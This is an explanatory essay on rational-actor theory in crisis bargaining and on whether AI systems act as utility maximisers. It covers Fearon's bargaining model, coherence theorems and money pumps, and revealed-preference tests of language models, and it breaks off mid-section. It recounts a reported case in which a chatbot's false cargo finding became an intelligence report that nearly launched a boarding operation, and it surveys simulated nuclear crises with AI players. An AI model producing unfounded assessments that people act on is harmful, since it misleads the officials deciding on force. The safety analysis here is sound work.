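# AI Systems as Rational Actors in International Bargaining and Crises

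## What is a rational strategic actor, and where does AI enter a crisis?

In international relations, a rational actor is a decision-maker, usually a state or its leader, who ranks the possible outcomes, forms beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks the action that does best by that ranking. The actor is strategic when the outcome also depends on what others do. Political scientists have used this model since the 1950s to explain arms races, deterrence and the outbreak of war. Governments now use AI systems to sort intelligence and estimate how rivals will react, and researchers have these systems play states in simulated crises. Some analysts expect governments to let AI systems negotiate or act one day. Whether the rational actor is a good model of these systems, or of a government that relies on one, depends first on the model's assumptions.

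### A crisis decision as a calculation

In October 1962 an American surveillance flight found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, President John F. Kennedy at first favoured air strikes, then ordered a naval blockade while he pursued back-channel talks with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) lists six options that Kennedy's advisers weighed: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Fidel Castro in secret, invade, bomb the missile sites, or blockade the island. The Air Force could not guarantee that bombing would destroy every missile, and a thorough attack needed at least 500 sorties. It would also kill Soviet troops, which made a Soviet attack on Berlin or Turkey likely. In the *Notes on Meeting with President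 Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Teaching American History), the Attorney General warns that a strike could end in general nuclear war. A blockade left the next step to Khrushchev, but it did not remove the missiles already on the island.

To model Kennedy as rational, an analyst specifies the possible outcomes, a utility for each, and Kennedy's beliefs about how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. With invented numbers, suppose the utility is 1 if the missiles are removed without war, 0.7 if they stay without war, and 0 if there is nuclear war. Suppose Kennedy also believes that a strike has a 0.8 probability of removing the missiles without war and a 0.2 probability of causing war, while a blockade has a 0.6 probability of removing them without war, a 0.35 probability of leaving them in place without war, and a 0.05 probability of causing war. The expected utility of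 an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The strike has an expected utility of 0.8 and the blockade has 0.6 + (0.35 × 0.7) = 0.845, so Kennedy chooses the blockade.

If the believed risk of war after a strike falls from 20 per cent to 10, the value of the strike rises to 0.9 and it becomes the best option, although Kennedy's aims have not changed. The choice switches at a risk of 15.5 per cent, and nobody in the room could have measured the risk that precisely. Kennedy's own estimate of the chance of disaster, which Allison (1969) quotes in the journal version of the essay, was "between 1 out of 3 and even".

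The probability that a blockade brings war depends on Khrushchev, who is making the same sort of calculation about Kennedy. Game theory models both choices at once. Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* describes the game of Chicken, which Cold War strategists often applied to nuclear crises. Each side can yield or stand firm, and each ranks the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If both yield, each gets 3. If one stands firm while the other yields, the firm side gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both stand firm, each gets 1.

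A player's best response is the action that serves it best given what the other does. In Chicken, that is always the opposite of the other's move. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Chicken has two equilibria in which one side yields and the other does not, and a third in which both randomise. Mutual compromise is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by standing firm instead. An analyst who knows that both governments are rational therefore still cannot tell from the payoffs which will back down, or whether they will collide. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that the prediction could draw on prominent landmarks, such as a border that both sides can see, but many game theorists thought this lay outside the theory.

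### Three meanings of "rational"

People who call an actor rational may mean that it reasons well, that its choices are consistent with one another, or that an observer can describe its choices as if it maximised something. Much confusion about AI systems comes from switching between these meanings without noticing.

An actor reasons well if it looks at the evidence, considers alternatives and draws sound inferences. It is consistent if its choices fit together. If it prefers a blockade to a strike and a strike to an invasion, it should not prefer an invasion to a blockade. Nor should it change course because today's briefing counts lives lost when yesterday's described the same outcomes as lives saved. Either quality can exist without the other. An adviser who argues superbly for the strike in the morning and the blockade in the afternoon, on the same facts, reasons well but is inconsistent,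 while a tripwire is consistent but does not reason.

The "as if" claim is the easiest to abuse. Allison describes how foreign-policy analysts habitually assume that if a nation performed an act, it must have had a goal for which that act was the best means. An ingenious analyst can always find such a goal for a single act. The claim has content only when one ranking of outcomes, fixed in advance, has to account for many choices, including some the analyst has not yet seen. In the strict sense, a utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can all be described as picking the option with the highest expected utility under one stable ranking of outcomes. Schelling required more. In the passage Allison quotes, strategic theory assumes conscious calculation from an "internally consistent" set of values, which is a stronger assumption than intelligent behaviour. Some theorists argue that a sufficiently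 capable agent must also end up consistent, but this needs an argument, because consistency is not part of what "capable" means.

### The bargaining range, and why rational states still fight

Crisis bargaining is bargaining between states in which each can use force if the talks fail. Its central puzzle is why states ever fight, since both would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B wins it. Whoever wins, the war costs A and B the amounts *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>.

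Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it accepts any share above 0.5. B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so it will concede A anything up to 0.75. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to war. This set of settlements is called the bargaining range. In general, it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's probability of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war. Its width is the sum of those costs. If A were stronger, the range would shift but not close. At *p* = 0.8, it runs from 0.7 to 0.95. So neither an imbalance of power nor the absence of a world government to prevent war is enough to explain why a war happens.

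The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the prize. Fearon thinks these assumptions are modest, and he identifies three things that could still stop two rational states from reaching a deal.

**Private information** is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose A, knowing of a new weapon, puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A demands more than 0.7 and B offers at most 0.65, so no deal satisfies both. If A tells B about the weapon, B has reason to discount the claim, because a weak A would gain by saying the same thing. Private information therefore blocks a deal only when combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, which keeps the other side uninformed. Fearon holds that two fully rational states with the same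 information should reach the same estimate, so he classes disagreements that arise because a problem is too complex for the analysts as bounded rationality. Analytical software would clearly be relevant to those cases.

A **commitment problem** arises when one side would gain later by breaking a promise, so nobody believes the promise now. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise permanently from 0.6 this year to 0.8 next year. B can expect 0.25 from fighting today but only 0.05 from fighting after the shift, and A could then push B's share down to about that level. A can promise to leave B with 0.4 forever, and both would prefer that to war, but next year A would gain by reopening the deal. Unless A can hand over enough today to make up for B's loss, B may rationally attack at once, even though neither side has misjudged anything.

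**Indivisible stakes** are the third candidate. If the prize must go whole to one side, the only possible settlements give A either 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Fearon doubts that this explains much, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns; he mentions Mafia families who allocate construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. This is plausible because a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better than war for both, but the loser could still choose to fight.

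### States are rational actors only roughly

Fearon concedes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and many scholars disagree with him about the word "unitary". Allison argued that a conglomerate of large organisations and political players makes policy. He asks the reader to imagine watching chess on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. A viewer would naturally assume one player with a plan, but after several games the pattern might better fit a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or a group of players with different aims who haggle over every move. In the Cuban case, the President's beliefs about what a strike would do came largely from the Air Force, the organisation that would carry it out. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), added the psychological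 objection that leaders misread each other in recurring ways and tend to fit new evidence to what they already expect.

Allison's alternatives have critics too. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein contends that the 1999 edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor fixes the first edition's conceptual problems. Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023), in *How States Think*, defend the older view that most states are rational most of the time, meaning that their leaders act on credible theories of how the world works and settle policy through real deliberation. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, a review of the book, objects that the case studies are too thin to show that this deliberation took place. The case study of Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam, for example, records that advisers met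 but hardly anything they said.

Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, their reply defends only the first of the three meanings of "rational." They reject expected utility as the standard. A government can deliberate well, using a respectable theory, and still lack the single stable ranking that Fearon's calculation requires. The bargaining model is best read as a benchmark. It describes what two ideal states would do, which helps show where to look for an explanation when real states act differently.

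### Five places for an AI system

An AI system can enter this picture at different points, and what it can disturb depends on where it stands.

| Role | What the system does | What it changes in the model | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Turns raw material into an assessment of the facts | The state's beliefs | In use |
| Adviser | Forecasts reactions or recommends an option to the people who decide | Beliefs, and which options get attention | In use |
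| Delegate | Chooses and acts within authority that a state has given it | The choice itself | Hypothetical for crisis decisions |
| Simulated adversary | Plays a rival in a war game or experiment | What planners expect the other side to do | In use in research |
| Independent party | Bargains with states for aims of its own | The number of players | Hypothetical |

The clearest public case of an AI analyst in a crisis dates from spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. CNN reported it on 18 September, and the accounts in other outlets all retell CNN's. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), from the Polish technology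 site Chip.pl, reports that the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. It says the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went out through normal channels. According to NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked at the underlying information, found the error and called the operation off.

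People made every decision in that chain. The Arab News article *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirming that his forces use AI tools and insisting that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. The ship case is consistent with both statements. The same article recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to report a computer warning of five American missiles as a confirmed strike, because a real first strike would have involved hundreds or thousands. Petrov knew he was looking at a machine's output, whereas the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship had a document in the usual format from an analyst, and much less reason to doubt it.

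Evidence for the adviser's role is thinner. The Arabic-language news site El Balad, in *قبل الضغط على الزناد*, relays a report by *TIME* that President Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok, a chatbot linked to Elon Musk, how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok's answers put Maduro's popularity very low, and American forces seized him some weeks later. This sequence does not establish that the answers changed anything, so the operation was at most an AI-assisted decision, meaning one that people make while relying partly on an AI system's analysis or recommendation.

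Simulated adversaries are common in research. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a war game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on leading AI models in simulated nuclear crises, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses such models as laboratory subjects for theories of conflict like Fearon's. An AI system's behavior in one of these games is evidence only about that system in that game. Drawing conclusions about a state also requires an argument about how the state would use the system.

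Discussion of AI as a delegate is so far mostly conjecture. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) considers nations guided by AI systems that exchange dozens of moves a day, while leaders hesitate to take back control because the exchange is too fast for them. He calls this a "radical future" and allows that leaders may never hand over most choices. He also had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play out strategy scenarios against each other, but describes the results as anecdotal. Even in his scenario the systems work for governments, and no state yet bargains with an AI system as a party in its own right.

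### How a language model arrives at a choice

The systems in most of these examples are language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. The user or experimenter supplies a starting text, called the prompt. In a simulated crisis, the prompt typically assigns a role ("you are the president of Blue"), describes the situation and lists the permitted actions. From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The model's "choice" is the action named in the finished text. If the probabilities lead to "blockade" seven times in ten and to "strike" the other three, a single run, meaning one complete answer or game, may show either. The prompt also contains the framing, which is wording that changes how a situation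 is presented without changing the options. Both the assigned role and the framing can shift the probabilities. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models, much like people, took more risks when outcomes were described as losses, yet in the three English-language geopolitical scenarios they chose to escalate only once in over 700 valid decisions. The procedure doesn't require the model to compute an expected utility, although it may write one out before answering.

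An observer can still ask whether the resulting choices look as if they maximised something. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does this for a simulated dispute over Greenland. It estimates the weights of a utility function from the choices of eight language models in six assigned roles, with at least 1,613 observations for each pairing of model and role. Such estimates can summarise behaviour compactly and may help to predict it. But each estimate describes a model in a particular role, because a model told to play a different government has different goals to act out. Whether a model has any stable ranking of outcomes across roles is a separate empirical question.

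## Does capability make an agent a utility maximiser?

Some theorists expect AI systems to acquire a stable ranking of outcomes as they become more capable. They reason that an agent with inconsistent preferences sometimes needlessly gives up things it wants, and that a capable agent would not keep doing so. The mathematics behind this view comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out in the 1940s which preferences an expected-utility calculation can represent.

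### What the theorem proves

Their theorem concerns preferences over gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one entry. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
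- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds at any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

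These axioms are stronger than they look. A government violates continuity if it would refuse to accept any risk of nuclear war, however small, in return for a better settlement.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. An outcome in between has utility p if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. In the invented example of Kennedy's choice, leaving the missiles in Cuba had a utility of 0.7, so he would be indifferent between leaving them there and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of removing them and a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war. A president who would refuse that gamble puts a higher utility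 on leaving the missiles, which makes the blockade even more attractive.

The theorem does not show that any person, state or AI system has such preferences. It is also not about losing money or being outwitted. A further argument is needed to conclude that capable agents will satisfy the axioms.

### Money pumps

The usual argument is the money pump, in which an agent willingly makes a series of trades and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates it with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, but it applies equally well to the stakes of a crisis. Suppose a small state settling a dispute with a larger neighbour can keep only one of a port, an alliance and a fishing ground. The agent negotiating for it prefers the port to the alliance, the alliance to the fishing ground, and the fishing ground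 to the port. No utility function fits these preferences, because the port would need a higher utility than itself.

The agent starts with the port. The neighbour offers the fishing ground in exchange, and the agent accepts. The agent then swaps the fishing ground for the alliance. The neighbour now offers to return the port for the alliance and $1 million, and the agent pays because it prefers the port to the alliance by more than that. It ends up with the port it started with and $1 million less. Its strategy was dominated, meaning that another strategy (refusing every trade) would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

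An agent that knew all the offers in advance would see that taking the alliance leads to the fine, so it would stop at the fishing ground, which it prefers to the port. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) therefore rearranges the trades. In a crisis version of his scheme, the neighbour announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the talks. The first is to keep the port and pay the fine. If the agent refuses, it can swap the port for the alliance, and if it refuses again, it can swap the port for the fishing ground. If it refuses all three, it keeps the port without paying the fine.

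The agent reasons backwards. If the talks reached the offer of the fishing ground, it would accept. Refusing the alliance would therefore leave it with the fishing ground, so it would accept the alliance. Refusing to pay the fine would then leave it with the alliance. It prefers the port with a fine to the alliance, so it pays. Foresight no longer helps because the agent's preferences themselves are the problem.

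Violating independence can also cost an agent money. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that *u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × *u*($1m) > 0.45 × *u*($5m), which contradicts the second preference. Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss that decides whether the game takes place, and a switch that selects the prize. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to select the $5 million gamble. If the game goes ahead, the player pays another penny to switch back to the certain million. Gustafsson offers money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and these are meant to work even on agents with foresight.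 For continuity, he finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument".

An agent can waste resources even when no opponent is exploiting it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and rejects a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives with the same money. To avoid such losses, he has to spend roughly as if every life had the same price, even if he never thinks of a specific figure.

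Yudkowsky concludes from cases like these that people may as well treat a powerful AI system as if it had consistent utilities, provided it is not visibly wasting resources. He accepts that perfect consistency takes too much computation to achieve, but argues that people would not be able to spot the remaining errors. He concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" than proofs.

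Training could push in the same direction. If developers reward a system for the final result of a long task, it scores worse whenever its choices lead it back to where it started. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that language models complied with the four axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, which is some evidence of a trend. But training corrects only the mistakes that occur during training and lower the system's score. Gustafsson's arguments cannot fill this gap, because he is asking what rationality requires, and he thinks an agent's chance of meeting a money pump is irrelevant to that question. That chance matters a great deal for predicting how AI systems will behave. A system trained mainly on coding and office work, for example, may never have had to trade a port for a fishing ground, so training may not have corrected inconsistencies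 in how it makes such trades.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a more basic objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So knowing that a system maximises some utility function is not enough to conclude that it has goals, let alone to identify them.

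It is easy to prove that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, we can list what it would do in every situation and define a utility function that equals 1 when the system follows the list and 0 otherwise. The system maximises this function, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The negotiator that paid to get its port back also counts as a utility maximiser, provided the analyst assumes that it prefers histories in which it loses the port and then regains it.

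Sometimes that description is right. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* observes that people often pay an airline and end up back at home, yet nobody thinks the airline has used them as a money pump, because they wanted the trip. Whether the negotiator wasted its $1 million depends on whether it cares only about what it has at the end or about the whole history of the talks. Allison's complaint that an analyst can always find a goal to fit a nation's action is a special case of the same problem.

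Gustafsson answers by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational agent is allowed to care about the difference. He thinks a rational agent is not allowed to care whether it could have kept the port for free. This preserves the money pump as an argument about rationality, but it helps less in predicting an AI system, since training might produce a system that cares about things Gustafsson would rule out.

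*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but replies that consistency and goals are still connected, because behaviour will look goal-directed whenever a utility function is a useful model of it. This seems right. The function invented for the twitching robot is as long as the list of everything the robot does, so it saves no work and predicts nothing new. But if a ranking of five outcomes correctly predicts a thousand choices, calling the top of the ranking a goal does little harm. An analyst can use this argument to judge when the model is worth using, but it doesn't show whether capable systems will fit the model.

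AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also holds that the arguments for consistency describe a real pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, though they do not guarantee it. It points out that this pressure acts only on entities whose choices could thwart their own preferences. The pressure cannot explain how a system comes to have preferences about ports and alliances in the first place. Shah himself expects people to build goal-directed systems, but his reason is that the builders would find them useful.

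### Leaving outcomes unranked

Thornley objects to the assumption of completeness. An agent may have no preference between two outcomes because it is indifferent, or because it has no ranking of them, which he calls a preferential gap. A small bonus or penalty shows which it is. If the negotiator is indifferent between the port and the alliance, even a tiny fine attached to the port will make it choose the alliance, but if it has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference. In Thornley's own example, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

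Suppose the agent prefers keeping the port to keeping the port but paying a fine, and does not rank keeping the alliance against either. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the port a higher number than the port with a fine, and give the alliance a number equal to both.

The neighbour now tries a new money pump. It offers the alliance in exchange for the port, and will then offer to return the port if the agent gives up the alliance and pays a fine. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might make both and end up paying a fine for a port it already had. It can avoid this by following a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to take an option worse than one it has turned down. If the agent keeps the port at the outset, the second offer doesn't arise. If it takes the alliance, it has turned down the port, and the port with a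 fine is worse than the port, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the alliance without paying a fine.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent passes up the port to reach a later choice between outcomes Y and Z, and the rule then excludes Y because it is worse than the port. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than the port, and the agent would have foreseen this and not passed up the port for two worse options.

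If completeness fails, other arguments for expected utility fail too. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume complete preferences, and so does the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that Yudkowsky calls the real argument for expected utility. Thornley concludes that no theorem proves the common claim in AI safety that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies.

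In the discussion below the essay, a critic calls this definition of a coherence theorem "pretty weird" and offers a small theorem of a different kind. If an agent puts a price on every switch between outcomes and nobody can use it as a money pump, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it rules out only cycles, and the critic grants that putting a price on every switch already assumes completeness. By the end they disagree mainly about whether earlier writers made a serious mistake.

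Gustafsson's book gives a more serious answer. He holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Once the port is gone, having given it up is a sunk cost, and an agent that does not rank the alliance against the port with a fine may rationally take either. A cautious agent should therefore not give up the port in the first place. But the neighbour can exploit this caution. It announces that it will make four offers in turn: the port with a fine, the port with a double fine, the alliance, and the alliance with a fee. Accepting any offer ends the talks, and refusing all four keeps the port for free. At the fourth offer, the agent might go either way, because it does not rank the port against the alliance with a fee. To avoid risking the fee, it would accept the third offer, the plain alliance. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between the port with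 a double fine and the alliance, which it does not rank against each other, so it might pay the double fine. To avoid that risk, it accepts the first offer and pays the single fine.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule also avoids this trap. It will not pay the double fine after refusing the single one, or accept the alliance with a fee after refusing it without one, so it can safely turn down the opening offer. The disagreement is therefore about whether it is rational to let past refusals guide a present choice. Gustafsson thinks it is not, and argues that sticking to plans creates problems of its own. Even if he is right about rationality, the neighbour gets no money out of an agent that remembers what it refused, so there is no loss for competition or training on results to correct. But a system that begins each round of talks with no record of the last one cannot follow the rule, and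 might pay after all.

### What a modeller needs besides consistency

Fearon's bargaining model requires much more than a consistent agent. The analyst needs a utility function over a short list of outcomes, such as the division of the territory and whether there is a war. In the earlier example, state A accepts any share of the prize above 0.5 because it cares only about how that share compares with what it expects from war. An AI negotiator could satisfy all four axioms and also care about who made the last concession. It would then treat a share of 0.52 offered as an ultimatum and the same share reached after talks as different outcomes, and the analyst could not predict its response to either from the 0.5 threshold.

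A utility maximiser must also be able to rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose an agent cannot rank war against any share between 0.45 and 0.55. It will accept 0.6 and reject 0.4, but its preferences don't determine what it will do with 0.52. If it follows Thornley's rule, the order of the offers matters too. Once it has refused 0.52, it cannot accept 0.5, although it might have accepted 0.5 as an opening offer. A neighbour that hardens its terms slightly could then end up in a war that a model with a single threshold would not predict.

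Finally, the ranking has to last, and the analyst has to know it before the crisis. The axioms constrain preferences at one moment, so a system could satisfy them today and again next month with a different ranking. That change would spoil the analysis of a commitment problem, which depends on what a state will want next year. Fitting a utility function after the crisis doesn't help, since some function fits any record of behaviour.

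## Do language models have stable preferences?

Before treating a language model as a utility maximiser, an analyst needs evidence that it ranks outcomes consistently, and that the ranking stays the same when the prompt changes but the options do not. Asking the model what it values is not enough, because it can describe its priorities and then choose against them. Economists had the same problem with consumers, so they checked whether people's choices contradicted one another instead of relying on what people said. Several research groups have applied these checks to language models.

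### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a model plays a defence minister with a budget of 10 to spend on drones and radars. In the first round a drone costs 1 and a radar costs 2, and the model spends the whole budget on 2 drones and 4 radars. In the second round a drone costs 2 and a radar costs 1, and it spends the whole budget on 4 drones and 2 radars. At the first round's prices the second basket would have cost only 8, so the model's choice implies that it prefers the first basket. At the second round's prices the first basket would have cost only 8, so its choice there implies the opposite preference. No stable ranking that values more equipment over less can account for both choices.

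The general rule against such contradictions is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, which also covers chains in which a buyer prefers a first basket to a second and the second to a third. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) sets out the theorem behind it, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function, under which more is better, makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford. Without the condition that more is better, a function that rates all baskets equally would fit any purchases, and the test would rule out nothing, just like the utility function for the twitching robot.

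An efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. The analyst multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1 before asking which other baskets the buyer could have afforded. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket costs 8 out of a budget of 10, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means that there are no contradictions, although the index can also be 1 despite a contradiction if a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget.

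A trader could also profit from the contradiction by buying the second basket for 8 in the first round and selling it to the minister for 10 in the second, then doing the reverse with the first basket, for a gain of 4 on sales of 20. This is the money pump again, and an experimenter can compute the gain from a list of purchases.

### Why easy tests flatter a model

According to Andrews, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks that involved risk, the timing of payments, sharing with others, and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. The model is long out of date, and the test was easy because it used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

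The example of drones and radars shows how easy such a test can be to pass. The minister contradicts itself only if it spends more than two-thirds of each budget on the more expensive item, which is radars in the first round and drones in the second. A model that divided its money at random would pass eight times in nine, and one that always spent half its budget on each item, regardless of price, would pass every time. A test with 50 rounds is harder to pass by chance because it has 1,225 pairs of purchases that could conflict. With a third good, three or more purchases can also be inconsistent together even if no two of them conflict directly.

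People do much worse on a test of that kind. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analyse an older experiment in which 154 people each chose among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. Only 20 of them avoided every contradiction, and the mean index was 0.870. The gap between this and GPT-3.5's 0.997 reflects the difficulty of the two tests as much as the consistency of the choosers. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found the index highly sensitive to the design of the experiment.

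A weakness that matters more for crisis simulations appears when models are assigned personas. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) gave models personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" and found that they satisfied the axiom substantially less often. If a persona only changed how the model ranked the options, compliance would stay the same, because the axiom accepts any ranking. The drop in compliance means that the model's choices fit a single ranking less well than before.

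Researchers routinely tell models to act as heads of state in simulated crises. Wen's personas were professions, so we don't know how large the effect would be for a president, but a model's good score without a role is weak evidence of how it would score in one. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* estimated separate utility weights for each pairing of model and role, which allows for aims that change between roles but does not guarantee that choices within a role are consistent. Andrews recommends using a single role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role.

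### Gambles, reasoning and fear

Even when a budget test involves risky payoffs, the revealed-preference axiom does not check whether the buyer weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility requires. Tak and colleagues, who found that reasoning before answering improves compliance with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, built a separate test for each axiom:

- Completeness: the model faces each choice twice, with the options in reverse order. It fails if its choice changes with the order, or if it answers that it cannot compare them.
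- Transitivity: the model compares three options in pairs. In one example it can lie to save a life, tell the truth and let someone die, or stay silent and let someone die.
- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rises in steps of five percentage points. A consistent chooser switches to the gamble once and does not switch back.
- Independence: the experimenters mix the same third gamble into both options and see whether the choice reverses.

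Thornley's agent, which leaves some outcomes unranked, would fail the first test, as would a model that picks whichever option comes first. The last two tests have a larger problem, because the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that passes has shown that it can pursue a goal the user supplies. That is useful in a delegate with clear instructions, but it is little evidence that the model has its own ranking of outcomes.

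The most informative results come from tasks without such a goal, in which Tak and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, with published findings about people. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, the model switched from one to the other almost exactly where their expected values were equal. It also showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Other results matched neither human behavior nor textbook rationality. The model set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, and it required less compensation for longer delays, though a larger version of the model did not show this second pattern. It also strongly preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, which matters because nobody states the odds in a crisis.

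Emotion changed the model's choices drastically. When the prompt told the model to act as if it felt mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. When told to act angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum. The researchers also induced fear by adjusting the model's internal activations, which made it gradually more cautious, though it still responded to the odds. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under either method, so much of the effect was a change in what the model chose rather than a loss of consistency.

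In a more troubling published transcript, a model under a fear prompt had to say which of two actions was morally better. The first would save one life for certain, and the second had a 25 per cent chance of saving five lives and would otherwise save three. The model chose the first, reasoning that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty. No attitude to risk could justify that answer, because the second action saves more lives in every case. A single transcript cannot show how common such answers are. The model was acting out fear because the prompt required it, much as it would play a frightened president if given that role in a war game.

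Expected utility also requires consistent beliefs. Suppose a model gives a rival a 60 per cent chance of backing down and a 50 per cent chance of standing firm. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome, priced at $0.60 and $0.50, with the winning bet paying $1. The model would spend $1.10 to get back exactly $1. Andrews proposes using such guaranteed losses to test a model's beliefs, because the test doesn't require knowing how the crisis will end. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found substantial inconsistencies of this kind even in models that reason at length, and that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore worth checking even in a system intended only for analysis, not for making decisions.

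### Probabilities read as preferences

The tests so far treat an answer as a firm choice, but a language model samples its answer from a probability distribution. Economists have a model for people who choose the better option more often but not always. Under the logit choice rule, the probability of choosing A over B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ(*u*(A) − *u*(B))</sup>)

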